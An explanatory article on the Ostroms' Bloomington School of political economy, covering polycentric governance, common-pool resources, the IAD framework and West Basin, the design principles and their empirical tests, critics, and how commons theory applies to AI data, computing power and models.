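# The Bloomington School: the Ostroms' polycentric governance and its use in AI governance

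## What is the Bloomington School, and how does it analyse institutions?

The Bloomington School is a tradition of research in political economy, the field that studies politics and economic life together. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom began it at Indiana University in Bloomington in the 1960s. Its members study how people make and enforce rules for things they share, such as fisheries, irrigation canals and local public services, often where several authorities overlap and none is in charge of the rest. They use "institutions" to mean all the laws, customs and other rules by which people organise their repeated dealings. Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for her part of this work. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence have since borrowed the school's ideas that users can manage a shared resource by their own rules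 and that many independent authorities can sometimes govern better than one.

### The Workshop and its name

The Ostroms moved to Indiana in 1965, where Vincent took up a full professorship. According to *The Ostrom Workshop* (Dekker and Kuchař, 2021), Elinor got a visiting post because the department needed someone to teach at 7:30 in the morning on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The couple ran a Monday colloquium for people from anthropology, business, economics, geography, law and political science. In 1973 they won approval for a research centre, the Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis.

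The Ostroms insisted on the word "workshop". Both were learning to make furniture from a local cabinetmaker, Paul Goodman, and Elinor Ostrom said that his shop, with its artisans and apprentices, was one reason for the name. At the Workshop, students worked on projects alongside faculty and argued with them as equals, although Dekker and Kuchař note that the Ostroms still set the direction of research.

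*Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* (Cole and McGinnis, 2015) traces the name "Bloomington School" to a 1988 article by William Mitchell, a political scientist outside the group. Mitchell compared three American centres of public choice, at Virginia, Rochester and Bloomington. Public choice applies the concepts and methods of economics to politics. At Virginia, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which constitutional rules self-interested citizens would agree to live under. At Rochester, William Riker and his students built mathematical models of voting and coalitions.

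The Ostroms followed public choice in taking the individual as the unit of analysis. People, including officials, respond to incentives, and those incentives depend on rules, including the constitutional rules that determine who may make the other rules. McGinnis (2020), in *New Institutional Economics*, notes that the school qualified this account with an idea from the political scientist Herbert Simon. People have limited information and limited ability to calculate, so they tend to settle for an option that is good enough. They may also break their promises, which is why monitoring matters so much in what follows.

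McGinnis contrasts the Ostroms' view of institutions with that of the economic historian Douglass North. North treated institutions mainly as constraints, the rules of a game that people find themselves playing. Elinor Ostrom also saw them as tools, and thought the players could stop, discuss the rules and change them. If users invent rules, researchers have to find out which ones, so the school did a great deal of fieldwork. Cole and McGinnis list formal models, statistics, laboratory experiments, simulations and remote sensing among the other methods that Elinor Ostrom and her collaborators used, sometimes several in one project.

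### Polycentric governance

The school's central concept, polycentricity, is older than the Workshop. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, responded to a complaint then common among American reformers that a large urban area had no government of its own, only counties, cities and special districts, with state and federal agencies on top. Critics called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge the pieces into one large unit, which the article calls "Gargantua".

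Vincent Ostrom (1972) returned to the argument a decade later in *Polycentricity*. He disputed the reformers' inference that two agencies working in one place must be wastefully doing the same job, because agencies may offer similar but distinct services to different groups of people. For example, the FBI and a town's police both deal with crime, but neither makes the other redundant.

Merging towns under a single metropolitan government also forces every service to one scale. McGinnis (2010), in *Elinor Ostrom*, distinguishes providing a service, which means deciding that a community will have it, from producing it, which means doing the work. A small town can decide how much policing it wants and send out its own patrols, because local knowledge counts for a lot on patrol. It would be foolish to build a crime laboratory that it needs twice a month, but it can buy laboratory work from the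 county or share the cost of a laboratory with its neighbours. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) pointed to two further advantages of keeping towns separate. Dissatisfied residents can move to the next town, and a town can drop a contractor who does poor work, which a neighbourhood inside a big city cannot do.

None of this shows that a patchwork of governments will in fact work well, and the three authors did not say that it would. Whether formally independent governments behave as a system was, they wrote, an empirical question. Vincent Ostrom restated the conditions for efficiency. Units of government have to match the scale of the problems they handle; they have to be able to cooperate on joint projects; and they need somewhere to take their conflicts. (The Ostroms' studies of police departments in the 1970s were an attempt to check the idea against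 evidence.)

Vincent Ostrom also admitted that the original article had said too little about shared rules. He turned to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who as far as he knew had coined the term "polycentricity". In Polanyi's sense, a polycentric order has many elements that act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Without those rules, the order would be merely fragmented, like ten towns that pump from one river with no court to hear their disputes and no duty to notice what the others take. Polycentric governance is therefore an arrangement in which several formally independent centres of decision take account of each other under shared rules. In centralised governance, one body holds final authority over an issue. Most real systems mix the two, as Ostrom acknowledged.

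The main criticisms of the 1961 article were that it was a market model, when markets are bad at supplying public goods, and that it defended the status quo. Vincent Ostrom rejected both. He had never proposed selling public services to individual buyers, and he thought reformers needed an explanation of how the existing system worked before they could predict the effects of changing it. He also argued that chaotic arrangements would not persist, so metropolitan government must have some underlying order. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an order can be stable and still serve people badly, and his case depends more on the three conditions.

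### Four kinds of goods, and Hardin's pasture

How people should organise depends partly on what they are sharing. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private and public, and Buchanan later added "club" goods. The Ostroms reworked the scheme in 1977, classifying goods by how difficult it is to exclude people from them and by how subtractable they are, meaning how far one person's use reduces what is left for others. Both properties are matters of degree.

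| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly to exclude users** | Common-pool resource: a groundwater basin | Public good: a weather forecast |
| **Cheap to exclude users** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a theatre performance |

The Ostroms added the common-pool resource as a new type of good. It is hard to keep people from using it, as with a public good, but it can run out, as a private good can.

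The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the danger of overusing a shared resource famous in a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain, say +1, while the damage from extra grazing, say −1, is split among all *n* herders, so each bears only 1/*n* of it. As long as there is more than one herder, the gain exceeds the herder's own share of the damage, so it is sensible to add the animal. Every herder does the same, and they keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Many readers concluded that users could never save such a resource themselves and that officials would have to impose rules from outside.

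The school replies that Hardin's phrase "open to all" describes open access, where anyone may use a resource and no rule limits use. The school defines a commons as a shared resource together with the community and the rules that govern it, and many real village pastures had such a community and rules. A common-pool resource can belong to a state, a company, a community or nobody, because its physical character does not determine who owns it. Elinor Ostrom divided ownership into five rights that users may hold: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Villagers can have every right they need to protect their forest without having the right to sell it.

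She also objected to using the prisoner's dilemma to model such cases. In that game, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Investigators keep the suspects in separate rooms, but herders can talk to each other and can sometimes change the rules under which they graze. They manage this in some places and not in others, and the school never denied that the outcome Hardin predicted happens. In laboratory experiments, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that his prediction was fairly accurate when users were strangers who could not communicate.

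### The IAD framework, worked on a groundwater basin

The school's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is a checklist that lets researchers record the same things about a fishery and a police force, so that they can compare the two. A theory is more specific than the framework because it specifies which items on the list matter and how they affect one another. A model defines a few of those items precisely enough to calculate with.

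Elinor Ostrom's doctoral research is a good worked example, although she finished it long before the framework existed and three years before Hardin's essay. Erik Nordman quotes her later remark that she had been studying the commons without knowing it. In *Public Entrepreneurship*, Ostrom (1965) followed the people who pumped water from West Basin, the last of three connected groundwater basins under the coastal plain of Los Angeles.

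An analyst begins with three outside conditions, one of which is the resource. West Basin borders the Pacific, and when pumpers draw the water table below sea level, salt water comes in. By 1945 they were taking over 75,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), far more than the natural inflow, and almost 47,000 acre-feet of sea water were seeping in each year. Lawns in schools and parks died when gardeners watered them. The basin was worth saving because replacing its storage with surface reservoirs would have cost an estimated $90 million to $150 million.

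The next condition is the community, which was large and mixed. It consisted of ten oil companies (which pumped about 36 per cent of the water), twenty other industrial firms, some 250 farms and other small users, seven cities, two county districts and twenty-one private water companies. They thought of one another as competitors.

The last is the rules-in-use, the rules people actually follow and enforce, whether or not anyone has written them down. No such rule capped total pumping. California law based claims to water partly on past use, so a producer who feared a future lawsuit had reason to pump more now. Producers also kept quiet about the shortage.

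These conditions shape the action situation, the setting in which people with given positions, options and information interact and produce outcomes. The analyst describes it much as a game theorist would, by listing the actors, their positions, the actions open to them, what they know, how their choices combine, which outcomes are possible, and who gains or loses. In West Basin in the early 1940s, a pumper who cut back alone would lose water and do little to keep salt out, and nobody knew how large the overdraft was. An analyst would expect overpumping to continue under those conditions.

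In 1945 the producers began to change the situation by forming an association to share information. In October of that year, two water companies and a city sued the other pumpers. The court asked a state agency to establish the facts, and the agency's 1952 report recommended a limit of 30,000 acre-feet a year, a cut of two-thirds from what producers were then pumping. Most large producers opposed that limit. After three years of negotiation, 46 producers, who accounted for over 75 per cent of production, agreed to cut their pumping by a quarter. Meanwhile, the area had voted to create a water district that could import water from the Colorado River, and the first deliveries in 1949 gave pumpers an alternative source. The court issued its final judgment in 1961.

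The hard part was getting anyone to sign first. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, explain that the producers solved this with a contingent contract, a promise that binds the signer only if enough others sign too. Blomquist and Ostrom give the threshold as 80 per cent, which does not quite match the dissertation's count of signatories, but the difference does not affect the argument. No producer risks saving water only for others to take it, and once the contract is in force any party can take a cheat to court.

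The framework has seven kinds of rule, one for each part of the action situation. The West Basin settlement contained all of them.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | West Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Holders of pumping rights, and a "Watermaster" who supervises them |
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a role | 99 parties received rights in 1961; others could buy or lease one |
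| Choice | What someone in a role may or must do | Pump up to a fixed quantity each year |
| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine | The cut took effect only when enough users had signed |
| Information | Who must tell what to whom | The Watermaster reported yearly on pumping, water levels and salt |
| Payoff | Who gains and who pays | Right-holders paid two-thirds of the Watermaster's costs, the state one-third |
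| Scope | Which outcomes are open to decision | Rights totalled 64,000 acre-feet, and the court could order further cuts |

Rules also exist at different levels. At the operational level, people make day-to-day choices, such as how much water to pump this month. At the collective-choice level, one level up, the people subject to the rules make and change them. In West Basin, they did this through the association's meetings and by negotiating quotas. At the constitutional level, people decide who may make such rules and by what procedure. The West Basin producers worked at this level too when they asked the state legislature, and then the voters, for a new kind of public district with power to replenish the basin. Distinguishing the levels is useful in practice because a dispute that looks hopeless at one level may be solvable at the level above.

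The 1961 rights added up to about twice what the state's experts had thought safe. Ostrom reported that salt water was still advancing, though more slowly, and that the incentives still did not make pumpers take full account of the costs they imposed on others. The district and a barrier of fresh water injected along the coast had to make up the difference. With two more decades of data, Blomquist and Ostrom found that pumping was down to the safe yield and that salt had done no further damage to water quality. Presumably the replenishment had raised the yield that counted as safe. McGinnis wrote in 2010 that the arrangements were mostly still in place.

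The case is an imperfect example of self-government. The producers designed the deal themselves, but they could not have made it last without a court, a state agency that measured the water, and a legislature willing to pass enabling laws. Blomquist and Ostrom say so and call the result a middle ground between private and public solutions.

### The eight design principles

In the 1980s the Workshop's researchers used the framework to code case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from around the world. Elinor Ostrom hoped to find out statistically which rules went with success. She could not. The cases contained 27 different boundary rules and 112 different choice rules, and what worked in one place failed in another. So she moved up a level of generality and looked for features that long-lasting institutions had in common and failed ones lacked. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990)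 lists eight. In plain words, and with her later refinements:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the condition of the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
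5. Penalties start small and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules (graduated sanctions).
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its governance in layers, with small units inside larger ones.

Elinor Ostrom offered her eight "design principles" as regularities found in cases, factors that seem to raise the odds that an institution will last. The name was unfortunate because it suggests that somebody designed an institution from the list. Ostrom said that the fishers and irrigators had no such principles in mind, and that "best practices" might have been a better term. Cole and McGinnis, though sympathetic, make a stricter claim than hers when they describe the principles as necessary for a community that wants to manage a vital resource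 over the long term. Ostrom repeatedly warned against applying a single blueprint everywhere. The principles do not specify which boundary rule to adopt or how large the first fine should be.

The Ostrom Workshop took its founders' name shortly before both died in 2012. In 2026 it lists seven research programmes: commons governance, cybersecurity and internet governance, data management and information governance, environment and natural resources, food and agrarian systems, political economy, and space governance. Scott Shackelford, a cybersecurity specialist, led the Workshop from 2019, first as acting and then as executive director. He became vice chancellor for research at Indiana University Bloomington in August 2025.

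## How strong is the evidence for self-governance, and what do critics say it misses?

Elinor Ostrom drew her design principles from cases that other researchers had happened to write up. Such a collection can show that self-governance is possible, but not how often it works or whether a government agency would have managed the same resources better. The school needed comparisons to answer those questions, and Ostrom reviewed several decades of them in her Nobel lecture, starting with studies of policing.

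### Police departments, canals and forests

Reformers expected merged police departments to be cheaper and better than small ones. In Indianapolis in the early 1970s, Ostrom and her students compared three suburbs that had their own small departments to similar nearby neighbourhoods patrolled by the city's department. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly officers came, and how they rated the service. Ostrom and her colleagues made further comparisons in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across all these cities, the researchers found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

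In a later study of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments produced more from the same inputs in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For crime laboratories and radio communication, areas with only a few producers were more efficient, which fits the Ostroms' view that the best scale differs between parts of a service. However, people who care about policing can move to a suburb that does it well, and matching the neighbourhoods does not rule out this as an explanation for the results. The studies are therefore better evidence against the reformers' general claim than for breaking up any particular city's police.

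The irrigation studies compare users with governments more directly. Farmers in Nepal built and ran many canal systems, while the state ran others. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam analysed more than 100 of these systems, measuring their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the tail end, and the harvest. After he allowed for environmental differences, the farmers' systems did better on all three. Later researchers enlarged the database to 229 systems and got the same result.

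Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, noted that in Lam's data, systems that farmers had built from mud, rock and sticks outproduced those with concrete and iron headworks that national agencies operated. She and the economist Roy Gardner attributed this to the repairs a crude dam needs every year. Farmers near the source need downstream farmers' labour for those repairs, so they have to leave them some water, but concrete headworks remove that need.

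Comparisons of farmer-run and agency-run canals may be biased in the farmers' favor for two reasons. Canals were not assigned at random, so agencies may have taken on the rivers that farmers had found too difficult, and statistical controls correct for that only partly. Also, a farmers' system that collapsed fifty years ago is missing from the data, whereas a failing government system can stay open on public money and so remain in the data.

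The forest results are more modest. In 1992 the Workshop began a research network whose teams measure trees and interview forest users in several countries. Tanya Hayes used its data to compare 76 forests that governments had legally protected with 87 publicly, privately or communally owned forests that had various uses. The forester or ecologist who had supervised the measurements rated each forest's density on a five-point scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two sets of forests. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that those that monitored more had denser forests, even after allowing for how dependent the groups were on the forest and how formally they had organised.

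Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal tracked changes in 152 forests. Regrowth was more likely where local enforcement was strong, but also where the forest had little commercial value and people depended on it less for subsistence. Some communities therefore succeeded with forests that were easy to protect. Ostrom concluded that the type of owner mattered less than whether the rules suited the local ecology and whether users thought them legitimate. Her conclusion undercuts the claim that only governments can protect forests, but it doesn't show that communities protect them better.

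### A commons in the laboratory

Self-governing users talk, watch one another and punish cheats, and field data rarely show which of these does the work. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tried them separately and together in a laboratory game. (The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that agreements without force behind them were only words.)

Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A token that a player keeps out of the common resource earns a sure 5 cents. The tokens that players put into it, *X* in all, together earn

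23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents,

which the players share in proportion to what each put in. The negative term represents crowding, since each extra token lowers the earnings of every token in the resource by a quarter of a cent.

If the group puts in *X* tokens in total, it gains 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents compared with keeping all its tokens outside. The gain is largest at *X* = 36, where it is 324 cents. A single player who puts in *x* tokens gains *x*(18 − 0.25*X*), and keeps adding tokens until 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* = 0. If all eight players reason this way, *X* = 8*x*, so each puts in 8 tokens and the total is 64. The group then gains 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

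The players face the same temptation as Hardin's herders. If they hold the total at 36 tokens, an average of 4.5 each, a player who adds one more gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lose about 7.9 cents.

For purely self-interested players in a game with a known end, theory predicts that talking will change nothing, because a promise costs nothing to break, and that nobody will pay a fee to fine someone else. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports what happened in the 25-token version, where a cheat can do more damage:

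| What the players could do | Share of the best possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine each other under imposed rules, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other under imposed rules | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then adopt fines by their own vote | 93% | 90% |

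Her 1999 article gives somewhat different figures, including −3 per cent for players who could neither talk nor fine each other and 62 per cent for those who talked before every round, but the ranking is the same. In the 10-token version, repeated talk raised the share from 34 to 99 per cent.

Players used the discussions to agree on a total and to scold whoever had exceeded it, although they could not tell who that was. Ostrom quotes one complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". The promises and scolding evidently mattered more than working out the best joint strategy, because when another experimenter, Moir, told players that strategy outright, their behaviour changed for only one round.

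When players could fine each other but not talk, the results were poor because they fined too much. Most fines went to people who had overinvested, but some players who had been fined took blind revenge on those they suspected of fining them.

The result most often cited in the school's favour is the one for fines that players chose themselves. Six groups had the chance to make such an agreement. Four did, and their members broke it in only 4 per cent of decisions. The two that declined reached 56 per cent of the maximum, with a defection rate of 42 per cent. Because the groups decided for themselves whether to make an agreement, the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

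Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues took the game out of the university and played a version with Colombian villagers who lived off nearby forests. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters announced the ideal limit on harvesting and backed it with a penalty and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Players under this weak outside enforcement harvested more than those who could talk, though strong enforcement might have worked as well as conversation or better. Researchers at Arizona State and Indiana, including Ostrom, ran another experiment in which players steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talk again did more than punishment, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

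Laboratory behaviour may also be somewhat related to behaviour at work. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that fishers on a Brazilian lake who contributed more in a similar game used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape.

### Do the design principles hold up?

The laboratory tests provide little evidence about boundaries, layers or recognition by governments. The main evidence on those comes from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, in which Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) coded 77 separate cases from 91 studies. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank where the description lacked that information. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and the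 community succeeded, or if the principle was absent and the community failed.

They split three of the eight principles in two. The table below lists the results from strongest to weakest.

| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
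| Clear boundaries around the group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Monitoring exists | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Users take part in changing rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
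| Government does not challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Governance in nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

Two forests in Nepal illustrate the top row. In one, households hired two guards, paid them from their own contributions and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

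Nested layers come last, and their result was the only one to miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. This is awkward for the school because nesting is the principle closest to polycentric governance. The case for many centres of decision therefore has to rely more on the police studies and on argument than on this review.

Cox and colleagues recommended splitting the principles on boundaries and on local fit into their component parts, separating monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource, and counting a community's customs among the "local conditions" that rules should suit. Ostrom adopted these changes. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well as the 60 that evaluated them openly. This is some evidence that the result doesn't simply reflect the three reviewers' ties to Ostrom; they worked at Indiana University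 and thanked her for comments. Most of the criticism came from nine theoretical papers, which averaged 2.3 on a five-point scale of support, while each kind of empirical study averaged 3.5 or more.

A bigger difficulty is that the principles tend to occur together. A village that hires its own guard probably also holds meetings and has some way of settling quarrels, so the results in one row of the table cannot be separated from those in another. Most cases had missing data, so the reviewers tested the principles one at a time, on as few as 22 cases. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor suggested that the principles share an underlying cause, which is that people who know they will go on depending on each other find it easier to set up good rules and to keep them.

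Causation can also run in reverse, with a forest's condition affecting whether people guard it. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already degraded. Elsewhere, people might guard only forests in good condition, which could make guarding look more effective than it is.

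Researchers can test a principle by introducing it in randomly chosen communities and seeing what changes. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson, Ro'ee Levy and colleagues did this for monitoring in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts* (2021). Across six countries, they randomly chose 400 communities to start monitoring a shared forest or water source and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 kept monitoring over the year. Resource use fell modestly, and users were modestly more satisfied. This is the best evidence that monitoring itself helps. It also complicates the school's account of self-governance, because the monitoring helped even though outsiders had started it.

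### Power, scale and property

Frances Cleaver, a leading "critical institutionalist", objects that the school looks for formal rules and overlooks the social life around them. In Nkayi District in western Zimbabwe, she found that villagers preferred long negotiation to imposing penalties. Their cooperation over water depended on family ties, shared labour, church groups and savings clubs. Such relationships have a history, and some people have more influence in them than others. A village assembly may be open to everyone even though a few households or officials make every decision.

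Cox and colleagues reply that such critics are describing participation that exists only on paper, and do not claim that real participation does harm. That is fair, but it makes the principle harder to test, since a researcher can record that an assembly exists much more easily than who is afraid to speak in it. Cox and colleagues also accept that the principles are incomplete, but argue that missing factors do not cancel the correlations they found.

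Their reply leaves open what counts as success. On the Andean canals of Huayncotas, farmers contribute labour in proportion to the land they irrigate and consider this fair. The arrangement satisfies the principle that benefits should match contributions, but it takes the distribution of land as given. Because the review asked whether communities had managed a resource well over the long term, a forest that villagers saved by shutting out their poorest neighbours could count as evidence for the principles. Lam's study of Nepal is less open to this objection because he measured how much water reached the farmers at the end of the canal.

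In *The Future of the Commons* (2011), the geographer David Harvey argued that good solutions at one scale do not necessarily add up to a good solution at a larger one. Nobody can bargain over the climate the way a hundred farmers can bargain over a stream. He pointed out that Ostrom's largest cases involved about 15,000 people and already needed nested layers of governance, which he regarded as a form of hierarchy under a more acceptable name.

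Ostrom compared the version of the game in which players cannot talk, and overuse the resource, to large unorganised groups harvesting from an international commons. In 1999 she conceded that wholly independent local systems have limits, and that larger bodies are better at resolving conflicts, gathering scientific knowledge and regulating resources of global extent. But she denied that the larger body has to direct the smaller ones. In West Basin, for example, a court could bind the pumpers, but they negotiated the quotas themselves.

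The disagreement is partly about whether to call such an arrangement a hierarchy. The empirical part remains open. Cox and colleagues say they cannot answer the objection because they coded only community-sized cases, though they find it plausible that proportional costs and ways of settling conflicts would matter at larger scales too. Some evidence also suggests that contact with a wider economy weakens local cooperation. The economist Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were stronger.

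The libertarians Walter Block and Ivan Jankovic argue in *Tragedy of the Partnership* (2016) that most of what Ostrom called commons are partnerships, a kind of private property with several owners. On this view, the successful villages she studied are evidence for private ownership, and only a resource that nobody owns is the kind of commons that leads to tragedy.

Much of this is a dispute over words, since Ostrom also distinguished the commons from open access. But calling a village forest a partnership hides differences that matter in practice. A business partner can usually sell their share or dissolve the firm, while villagers may hold their rights only as long as they live there and be unable to sell them. Ostrom's five separate rights describe this arrangement more exactly than the label "private" does. Block and Jankovic have a stronger case against readers who take her work as an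 argument against private property, since she found that private, communal and government ownership each succeeded in some forests and failed in others.

### How polycentric systems go wrong from within

Members of the school have also worried that polycentric systems can fail even without a drought or a hostile government. Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel examined such failures in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020). One cause is inequality. A system with many centres offers many places to press a claim, and people with money, time and lawyers can use all of them, so their early advantages may grow.

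Change also tends to come in small steps, because so many bodies have to adjust to one another, and this may be too slow for a large problem. Every new district or joint board, however sensible, makes the system harder for residents to understand. Decision-making centres can fail to coordinate or divide along deep social lines. They may also pursue such different aims that people cannot agree on what would count as success for the system as a whole.

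McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel offer a theory of these failures but do not estimate how common they are. The older field studies do not either, because most of them compared places at a single time and would have missed a slow decline. Vincent Ostrom's requirement that governments have somewhere to take their conflicts should help with failures of coordination. It does less to reduce inequality, because a court acts only when someone brings a case, and the people a polycentric system serves worst may be the least able to bring one.

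## Can the data, computing power and models behind AI be governed as commons?

The school developed its theory of the commons by studying resources that can run out, such as water, timber and fish. But any number of laboratories can copy a dataset without depleting it. The same is true of a model's weights, the numbers that an AI system acquires in training and that anyone with a copy can run. In the Ostroms' table of goods, published data and weights are public goods.

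### What is scarce when files are free to copy

Elinor Ostrom had already faced this difficulty when she studied scholarly publishing with Charlotte Hess, who directed the Workshop's research library. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) granted that most knowledge is not subtractable and that people gain when more of them share it. They separated ideas from the artifacts that express them (books, files, databases) and from the facilities that store those artifacts. Using the theory of relativity takes nothing from anyone, but a library has limited space, staff and money, and they classed libraries with irrigation systems as common-pool resources.

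Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to AI and makes it more explicit. Somebody has to remove duplicates from a dataset, document its sources, host the files, track consent and defend the licence. That labour is limited, and a dataset deteriorates if nobody maintains it.

The main problem then is getting people to contribute. Hess and Ostrom's example is a university's online archive of its researchers' papers. The free rider is the professor who never deposits anything, not the stranger who downloads a paper, since downloads make the archive more worthwhile. A year after the University of Kansas endorsed such deposits, its archive held only about 650 records.

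The economist Rufus Pollock objected in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that comparing knowledge to seas and rivers hides a fundamental difference, since only physical resources are subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Hess and Ostrom had made a similar point, warning that open access to information is unlike open access to land. If nobody needs to limit use, the design principles about limits matter less, and the case for calling data a commons depends on its need for upkeep.

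Computing power seems to fit the original theory better. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, listed mainframe computers among common-pool resources, with processing units as what users take. When one team uses an hour of processor time, that hour is unavailable to other teams. Such a resource, like a fishery, needs separate rules for who gets access and how much each user takes.

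Computing power only partly fits the definition, though, because a common-pool resource must also be hard to keep people out of, and a computing centre can refuse someone an account. Garrido-Merchán himself describes computing power as easy to measure and to deny. That makes it closer to a private good by the Ostroms' definitions, one its owner may choose to share. The usual complaint about AI computing is that a few companies exclude nearly everyone else, whereas Hardin's herders suffered because they could not keep anyone out.

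Electricity is similar in that it is subtractable, but a utility can meter it and cut customers off. The water that cools data centres may be the closest match to the school's old cases, because a data centre that draws on an aquifer shares it with other pumpers, as water users did in West Basin.

### Five layers and ten types of institution

Garrido-Merchán divides what AI depends on into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation (mainly test sets, documentation standards and shared software), and energy. He pairs each layer with each of Ostrom's eight design principles, which gives a grid of forty cells, and asks how far existing institutions fill each cell. He counts an institution as a commons if a defined community, rather than a private owner or a statute, sets the rules for access, contributions and benefits. He finds ten recurring types of institution.

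| Type of institution | Layers it pools | Principles on which Garrido-Merchán rates it strong |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | Boundaries, settling disputes, recognition |
| Data cooperative | Data | Matching benefits to contributions, collective choice, recognition |
| Open dataset | Data, knowledge | Boundaries, matching benefits to contributions, nesting |
| Indigenous control of data | Data | Boundaries, collective choice |
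| Federated learning consortium | Data, computing | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring |
| Public computing pool | Computing, energy | Monitoring, recognition, nesting |
| Open-weight collaboration | Computing, models, knowledge | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring |
| Open-source and knowledge project | Knowledge | Matching benefits to contributions, monitoring, nesting |
| Energy cooperative | Energy, computing | Matching benefits to contributions, collective choice |
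| Public AI programme | All five | Collective choice, recognition, nesting |

In a data trust, people transfer the rights over their data to a trustee who must by law act in their interest. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who proposed the idea in 2019, wanted many trusts with different terms, so that dissatisfied members could switch. A data cooperative works more like a credit union. Its members own it, vote on its rules and share what it earns from analysing their data. A cooperative may lack the computing power to do much with the data, and a large one has trouble monitoring its members.

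Federated learning trains a shared model without pooling the data. In a consortium of hospitals, for example, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends out only the resulting model updates. Whether this is self-government depends on who chooses what the model should learn. If a coordinator decides and the hospitals only opt in, they have little collective choice, as Garrido-Merchán acknowledges. His table nevertheless lists collective choice as a strength of federated learning.

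The data layer also shows that openness alone does not make a commons. Volunteers record sentences for Common Voice, a multilingual speech collection, and agree to put the recordings in the public domain. LAION-5B, a huge open collection of captioned images, has faced disputes over consent and harmful content, and it began without the monitoring or sanctions that might have dealt with them. Advocates of Indigenous control of data argue that a people may restrict the use of data about itself, so a dataset open to all can still violate the authority of the community it describes.

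Garrido-Merchán rates the data layer as the most evenly developed, and graduated sanctions and the energy layer as the least. He doesn't list sanctions as a strength of any of his ten types of institution. Most of these institutions can only expel an offender, which has little effect on someone who has already downloaded the file. The energy layer lags because few projects account for the energy they use.

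These ratings, on a four-point scale, are his own qualitative reading of published work, which he calls "a map, not a measurement". His table's only examples of the data trust and the data cooperative are the articles that proposed them, so the most developed layer consists partly of plans. He also claims that institutions last longer when they pool several layers, which is plausible because a cooperative without computers depends on whoever has them. But the claim is still a hypothesis, because he does not compare institutions that survived with ones that failed, while Cox and colleagues did so for forests and fisheries.

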